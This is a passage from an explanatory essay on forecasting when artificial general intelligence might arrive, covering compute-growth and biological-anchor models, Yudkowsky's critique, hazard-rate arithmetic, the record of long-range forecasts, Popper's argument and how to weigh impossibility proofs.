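In 2023 Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median date of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into it in 2025, the date moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches the current mood among forecasters. This agreement is weak support for the model, because those forecasters are looking at much of the same evidence and nobody has yet built the system they are predicting.

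The post also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He argued that the model's forecast was too certain because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

### When the lines would cross

Once someone has chosen a requirement and a growth rate, finding the date takes one line:

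years = ln(R / C) / ln(g)

Here *R* is the effective computation required, *C* is the amount used in the largest training run so far, and *g* is the growth factor per year. If *C* is 5 × 10^26 operations, for example, a requirement of 10^30 is 2,000 times as much, and one of 10^36 is two billion times as much.

| Growth in effective computation each year | Years to 10^30 | Years to 10^36 |
|---|---|---|
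| 3.6 times (Cotra's forecast) | 5.9 | 16.7 |
| 5 times | 4.7 | 13.3 |
| 10.7 times (Epoch's estimate) | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| 15 times | 2.8 | 7.9 |

Counting from the end of 2026, the dates run from 2029 to 2043. With 15-fold growth a year, a millionfold disagreement about the requirement shifts the date by only five years, so the choice of anchor mattered less than critics of the 2020 report expected. Astral Codex Ten says that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours to days would hardly have changed the result.

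The short waits depend on growth continuing, however, and that is harder to believe for more distant targets. Suppose that computation grows fivefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give growth of 15 times a year. Reaching 10^36 would then take about 340,000 times as much actual computation as the largest run so far. Davidson expected a dollar to buy about a third more computation each year, which would make computation roughly ten times cheaper by then. Spending would still have to rise about 35,000-fold. If the largest run costs $1 billion now, the run that reaches 10^36 would cost $35 trillion, nearly a third of what the world produces in a year.

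A run that reached 10^30 would cost about $40 billion, which the richest companies could afford. If spending stopped rising today, cheaper chips and better algorithms would still multiply effective computation by about four each year. At that rate, reaching 10^36 would take 15 years, provided that algorithms kept improving as fast without ever-larger experiments to test them on.

### The objection to using the brain at all

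None of this checks the requirement itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the requirement cannot be derived from biology. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and to bring human-level AI with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but nobody had built human-level AI.

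Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power each level of knowledge requires. Moravec could graph only the first of these. The computing power required keeps falling as knowledge grows, and the brain is at most evidence of how much evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers clearly use energy differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison of computing power seriously only because they know so little about either.

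He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, and he thinks a skilled designer could build a mind that needs less computation than a brain.

Yudkowsky imagines Moravec replying that engineers with as much computing power as a brain should be able to work out how to use it, which is a version of the evolutionary argument. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already have matched the eyesight and agility of spiders.

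Cotra's model is easier to defend than Moravec's, because it includes the cost of training and the growth of knowledge, which Moravec left out. Its defenders treat it as a rough limit on how late AGI could arrive. They argue that if brute-force training would work with some very large amount of computation, someone should manage it by the time that amount is affordable, and a cleverer idea could only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable use of the anchors, but it doesn't justify a median, because the latest plausible date is usually well after the best guess.

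The brain comparison can mislead. In 2022, researchers found that developers could get better results from the same computation by training models on more data. Cotra had assumed that a model twice as large needs about 1.7 times as much data, but the new work suggested twice as much. Because she had based her model's size on the brain, this discovery pushed her forecast later even though it made training more efficient. Several readers of her update objected that the discovery should have moved the forecast earlier, since developers could still use the old method. They seem to be right, unless a model has to be about as large as a brain.

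Cotra's other prediction, that AI would improve steadily as computation grew, has been more accurate. Yudkowsky expected some new approach to make such calculations obsolete, but Astral Codex Ten finds that none has done so yet. Computation has been a good guide to how quickly AI improves, but it doesn't show how much improvement AGI requires.

### What the two methods leave out

Davidson's forecast deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. The biological anchors model, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes as treating computation as the key bottleneck, also leaves out most of this. If the real bottleneck is something else, such as a lack of records of skills that people never write down, reaching the model's computing threshold would change little.

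Like the AI Impacts surveys, both methods leave out the chance of a ban or an agreed slowdown, and neither estimates when a machine might have goals of its own.

Forecasts from base rates and from computing power differ in how useful they are to someone who thinks AGI may be impossible. The biological anchors method assumes that some amount of computation would be enough, which Penrose, Jaeger, and Landgrebe and Smith deny. Cotra's 2020 forecast put about a fifth of its probability on dates after 2100 or never, but it can't distinguish a requirement that is too expensive to meet from one that no computer could meet.

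Davidson's method can include the doubt directly. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible. Each failed year is certain if AGI is impossible and only likely if it is possible, so failure slowly raises that figure. After n failures it becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (m − 1) / (n + m − 1))

With n = 70, the results are:

| Chance given to the first year, if AGI is possible | Chance that AGI is impossible, as of 2026 | AGI by 2100 |
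|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 3% |
| 1/100 | 30% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 24% | 13% |

The most optimistic starting point now gives the lowest forecast. Someone who was sure that AGI would be easy if it were possible has to take seventy years of failure as a sign that it is impossible. Davidson found such large changes in belief implausible and counted them as a reason to start below 1/20. For someone who always expected a long wait, the failures are only weak evidence that AGI is impossible.

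A doubter who starts with a 50% probability that AGI is impossible, instead of 20%, and a first-year chance of 1/300 ends up with a 55% probability that it is impossible and a 7% probability of AGI by 2100. The starting probability has to come from judging the arguments against machine intelligence, because counting failures can only adjust it, and no count can change a starting probability of 100%.

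## How well anyone can predict a century ahead

Someone who distrusts surveys, base rates and computing trends may say only that AGI won't come within a century. That is also a forecast, and usually a very confident one, though it can sound like a refusal to forecast.

### What "not within a century" commits a person to

The annual hazard is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. If it has the same value *h* every year, the chance of getting through one year without AGI is 1 − h. The chance that AGI arrives at some point in *T* years is

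1 − (1 − h)^T

| Chance each year | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.69% | 6.7% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 1.0% |

A sceptic who gives AGI a 1% chance next year, and the same chance every year after that, implies that it will probably come within the century. Someone who is 99% sure that it won't come in that time must put the annual chance at about 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

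People often get this calculation wrong. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, describe two tempting shortcuts: adding up a hundred yearly chances of 1%, which makes the event certain, and averaging them, which leaves the chance at 1% for the whole century. In their data, most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised that figure less for longer periods than the formula above implies they should have.

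A radioactive atom is no more likely to decay when it is old, so a constant hazard, meaning the same chance each year, describes it well, but that assumption can mislead badly about research, which builds on earlier work. If the hazard for AGI were 0.1% a year for 30 years and 3% a year for the next 70, the chance over the century would be 88%, but someone who assumed the hazard would stay at 0.1% would calculate 10%. The hazard could also fall, because of a ban or because a boom in spending ended without producing AGI.

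When the yearly chance of AGI is uncertain, the estimate of it falls with each year that passes without AGI, as in Davidson's model. Suppose someone gives even odds that AGI is impossible, and otherwise a 2% chance that it arrives in any given year. Their chance for next year is 1%, and their chance over the century is 43%. If the yearly chance stayed at 1%, the chance over the century would be 63%.

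But however the yearly chance changes over time, 99% confidence that the event won't happen within a century is not easy to justify. It requires the yearly chances to add up to no more than about 1% over the century, and a single decade at 0.1% a year would reach that limit.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also employed Davidson and Cotra, wanted to know how far to trust forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that he searched for collections of old forecasts and commissioned a new study of them, but could learn little from either.

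Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean a chess computer or a robot scientist. Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (the actual level was about 370). But forecasters seldom gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone who was right half the time did well if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly if they claimed 90%. Often nobody had planned to check the answers. Muehlhauser also found that studies rarely compared forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the current trend, so he couldn't tell whether the forecasters had shown skill or chosen easy questions.

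Forecasts about independent agency would be even harder to score. If someone predicted that a machine would have goals of its own by 2126, Jaeger and Dennett would look for different evidence and could disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts for nearer dates were more accurate, as were forecasts made with quantitative methods. Expert forecasts were best on whether something would happen, and quantitative forecasts were best on when. Forecast dates were too late about as often as they were too early, which counts against the common assumption that technology always takes longer than forecasters expect.

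Fye and colleagues also concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser was not convinced by their comparison. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess is right half the time, but it is unclear what a random guess about the date of a new invention would be.

Forecasts about computers have been more accurate than most. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasts, though AGI is a much bigger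 step than most innovations of the kind Kahn and Wiener listed.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

The study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors avoids several of the problems that Muehlhauser found, because its questions were precise and its forecasts were given as probabilities. Tetlock questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists and the rest well-educated generalists. They estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, after a verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation. All of these forecasts could be scored by 2022.

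The researchers used the Brier score, which for each forecast is

(f − x)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table also shows how a forecaster would have scored by giving every country the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

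| Question and period | Specialists | Others | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts were less accurate further ahead, but at 25 years both groups' forecasts were still more accurate than the average frequency alone on both subjects. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to those that didn't. Expertise on borders, by contrast, did not improve predictions about them.

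Tetlock and colleagues have good evidence that some people can predict some political outcomes 25 years ahead, but the evidence is narrow. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. They describe their questions as easy ones from a placid period of history. A nuclear specialist in 1997 could find out which governments had weapons programmes, but nobody has a comparable list of what AGI still requires.

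The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. The specialists' average was 11% within 25 years, against 18% for the others. Nobody used them, so the specialists scored better. Over 100 years, the two averages were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, because they had given it a lower probability. Forecasts of AGI have the same weakness, since a single outcome, either AGI's arrival or a long delay, will settle most of them at once.

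Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to their results and extended them. On the borders questions, the projected error reaches that of a coin toss just after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists are still projected to do better than a coin toss after 100. But the curves are based on only three forecasting periods, the longest being 25 years, so the projection for a century is mostly guesswork.

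Nobody can yet directly check how accurate forecasts a century ahead are. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, says he knows of no dataset of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead that would allow this. He also warns against reading too much into Tetlock's earlier remark that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", because it was still significantly better than chance.

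### Past predictions about AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That is close to HLMI, which did not exist by 1985.

Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, made the opposite mistake in September 1933 when he dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A team in Chicago produced one in December 1942.

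Both men were leading experts in their subjects, so expertise doesn't prevent large errors in either direction, but two anecdotes can't show which error is more common. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of examples like these, with each side choosing the ones that support its view.

Armstrong and Sotala (2015), in *How we're predicting AI*, collected 95 dated predictions of when AI would arrive. The predictions contradicted one another considerably, and the most common ones put AI 15 to 25 years away. If people always predict AI in about twenty years, the date reflects what is comfortable to predict more than it reflects anything about AI. Twenty years is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check.

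Another well-known finding of the paper, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet that the two researchers had built and interpreted wrongly, and they agreed with her. The correction doesn't show that experts predict well, only that the paper gave no reason to think they predict as poorly as amateurs.

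*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the 15-to-25-year pattern comes from a small dataset. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* points out that public predictions are also an unrepresentative sample, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to announce it. A survey that Donald Michie published in 1973 asked a broader group of researchers when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Their most common answer, "more than 50 years", has held up much better than Simon's prediction.

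The predicted date also doesn't always stay the same distance away. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for HLMI was 45 years ahead in 2016 and 18 years ahead in December 2024. The second figure falls inside the suspicious range, but the distance shrank by 27 years in eight years, so the date isn't simply receding. The researchers surveyed may have been responding to real progress, general excitement, or both.

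People learn to judge well when they get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do every day. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, notes that people trying to predict the first human-level AI get none. This is another reason to expect poor judgement, and it applies equally to people who are sure that human-level AI is a long way off.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

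The philosopher Karl Popper thought that logic itself limits this kind of prediction. His argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) runs roughly like this:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on discoveries.

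AGI seems to be a good example of an invention that can't be fully described in advance. If building it requires ideas that nobody has had yet, then anyone who could fully describe how it will work would already have those ideas.

The argument rules out that kind of detail, but not every claim about when a discovery will come. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom could have bet, without knowing a single proof, that someone would solve at least one of his 68 chosen Erdős problems by the end of the year, and he would have won. Saying that an event has a 30% chance requires even less knowledge, because it doesn't claim that the event will happen. Popper himself accepted some predictions about society, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions.

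Progress that comes from many discoveries can also be easier to predict than any one of them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-term progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular. A forecaster can extend such a trend without predicting the breakthroughs behind it.

Popper's argument is stronger if AGI depends on one or two missing ideas. Chip price trends are little help in predicting when someone will have a particular insight, and no trend shows how many insights are missing. In that case, nobody has much basis for predicting a narrow range of dates.

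But if Popper's argument rules out a confident forecast of "by 2060", it also rules out a confident "not within a century". The second forecast claims that nobody will find the missing ideas before 2126, which is also a claim about the growth of knowledge. The objection wouldn't apply to someone who could prove that there is nothing to find, as physicists can for perpetual motion.

### Allowing for a flawed proof

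Penrose and others claim to have shown that computers cannot reach human-level intelligence. Even a reader who finds such an argument convincing has reason to put the chance of AGI within a century above zero. As *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains, an argument gives the probability of an event assuming the argument is sound, so the reader also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't.

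Let *X* be the arrival of AGI within a century and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the reader has 90% trust in an impossibility proof and thinks that, if it fails, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a century. The result is

0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

or 5%. That corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.05% a year, five times what 99% confidence in "not within a century" allows. The table gives the result for other starting points.

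| Trust in the proof | 20% chance of AGI if it fails | 50% chance if it fails | 80% chance if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 90% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

An argument deserves only as much trust as its weakest part. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because he didn't know about radioactivity, which keeps the Earth warm. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model had left out the contribution of one ingredient.

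Impossibility arguments about AI tend to combine secure mathematics with a much less secure model. Nobody doubts Gödel's theorem, but people do doubt that a mathematician resembles the perfectly self-trusting reasoner in Penrose's argument. Someone who gave 99.9% to the theory, 99% to the derivation and 70% to the model would have about 69% trust in the whole argument, since

0.999 × 0.99 × 0.7 ≈ 0.69

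The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues has a similar weakness, because Guerzhoy's main objection is to the way it represents human behaviour.

Flaws can go unnoticed even when a great deal is at stake. Before physicists in New York State began running a powerful particle collider, they produced a safety report to show that it wouldn't destroy the Earth. Part of the reasoning was that natural collisions had never done so. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. (They found a way to repair the argument, and the estimated risk remained tiny.)

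Several independent arguments would deserve more trust than one. If a reader were 90% confident in each of two independent proofs, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%, and the 5% above would fall to 0.5%. But the arguments against AGI are related. Jaeger's argument and the one by Landgrebe and Smith both rely on the idea that no formal description can capture how living things behave, so if that idea were wrong, both would be weaker.

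Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, uncertainty about an argument can lower a probability as easily as raise it, but it can only raise an estimate of zero. By the same reasoning, it lowers estimates close to 100%. If an argument implies a 99.9% chance of AGI within a century, someone who is 90% confident in the argument, and would put the chance at 50% if it were wrong, gets an overall estimate of about 95%.

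The reader has to supply the number in the formula that is hardest to estimate. A failed proof that AGI is impossible is no evidence that AGI is near, so the 50% has to be based on something else, such as surveys, base rates or the state of the technology.

### Whether such numbers are false precision

Critics can reply that the 90% and 50% figures are made up, and that their product is therefore made up too. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some distant events, such as the obsolescence of a new invention. Planners now use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people cannot agree on how a system works or on the probabilities of its outcomes, and the question of AGI within a century seems to be one of them.

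Forecasters' behavior provides some evidence for this view. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the long-range numbers from such a tournament are "more like opinion polls" than forecasts.

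The critics are right that nobody can justify choosing 5% over 6%. But someone who says "not within a century" without giving a number is still judging the chance to be low, and the arithmetic shows how low it must be to justify near-certainty. Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to spot, such as giving AGI a steady 1% chance each year while calling it very unlikely this century.

A range can express the uncertainty more accurately than a single number. Suppose a reader is 70 to 95% confident in an impossibility proof, and puts the chance of AGI within a century at 20 to 80% if the proof is wrong. The overall chance is then between 1% (0.05 × 0.2) and 24% (0.3 × 0.8). This range is wide, but it excludes both "certainly not" and "more likely than not".

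Giving a range of probabilities instead of a single number also has problems. Choosing the ends of the range depends on judgement as much as choosing a single number does, and a range wide enough to satisfy everyone would run from 0 to 100% and be useless. Ranges are also harder to score, because a range of 1 to 24% is compatible with almost any outcome of a single event.

Forecasts this far ahead are mainly useful for making decisions. A government with the range above might think a modest AI safety research programme worth its cost even at 1%, so it could start one without a better estimate. It could also see that 24% is too low to justify closing its medical schools. But a choice that made sense at 20% and not at 5%, such as rebuilding the tax system so it didn't depend on wages, would require a narrower range than anyone can defend.
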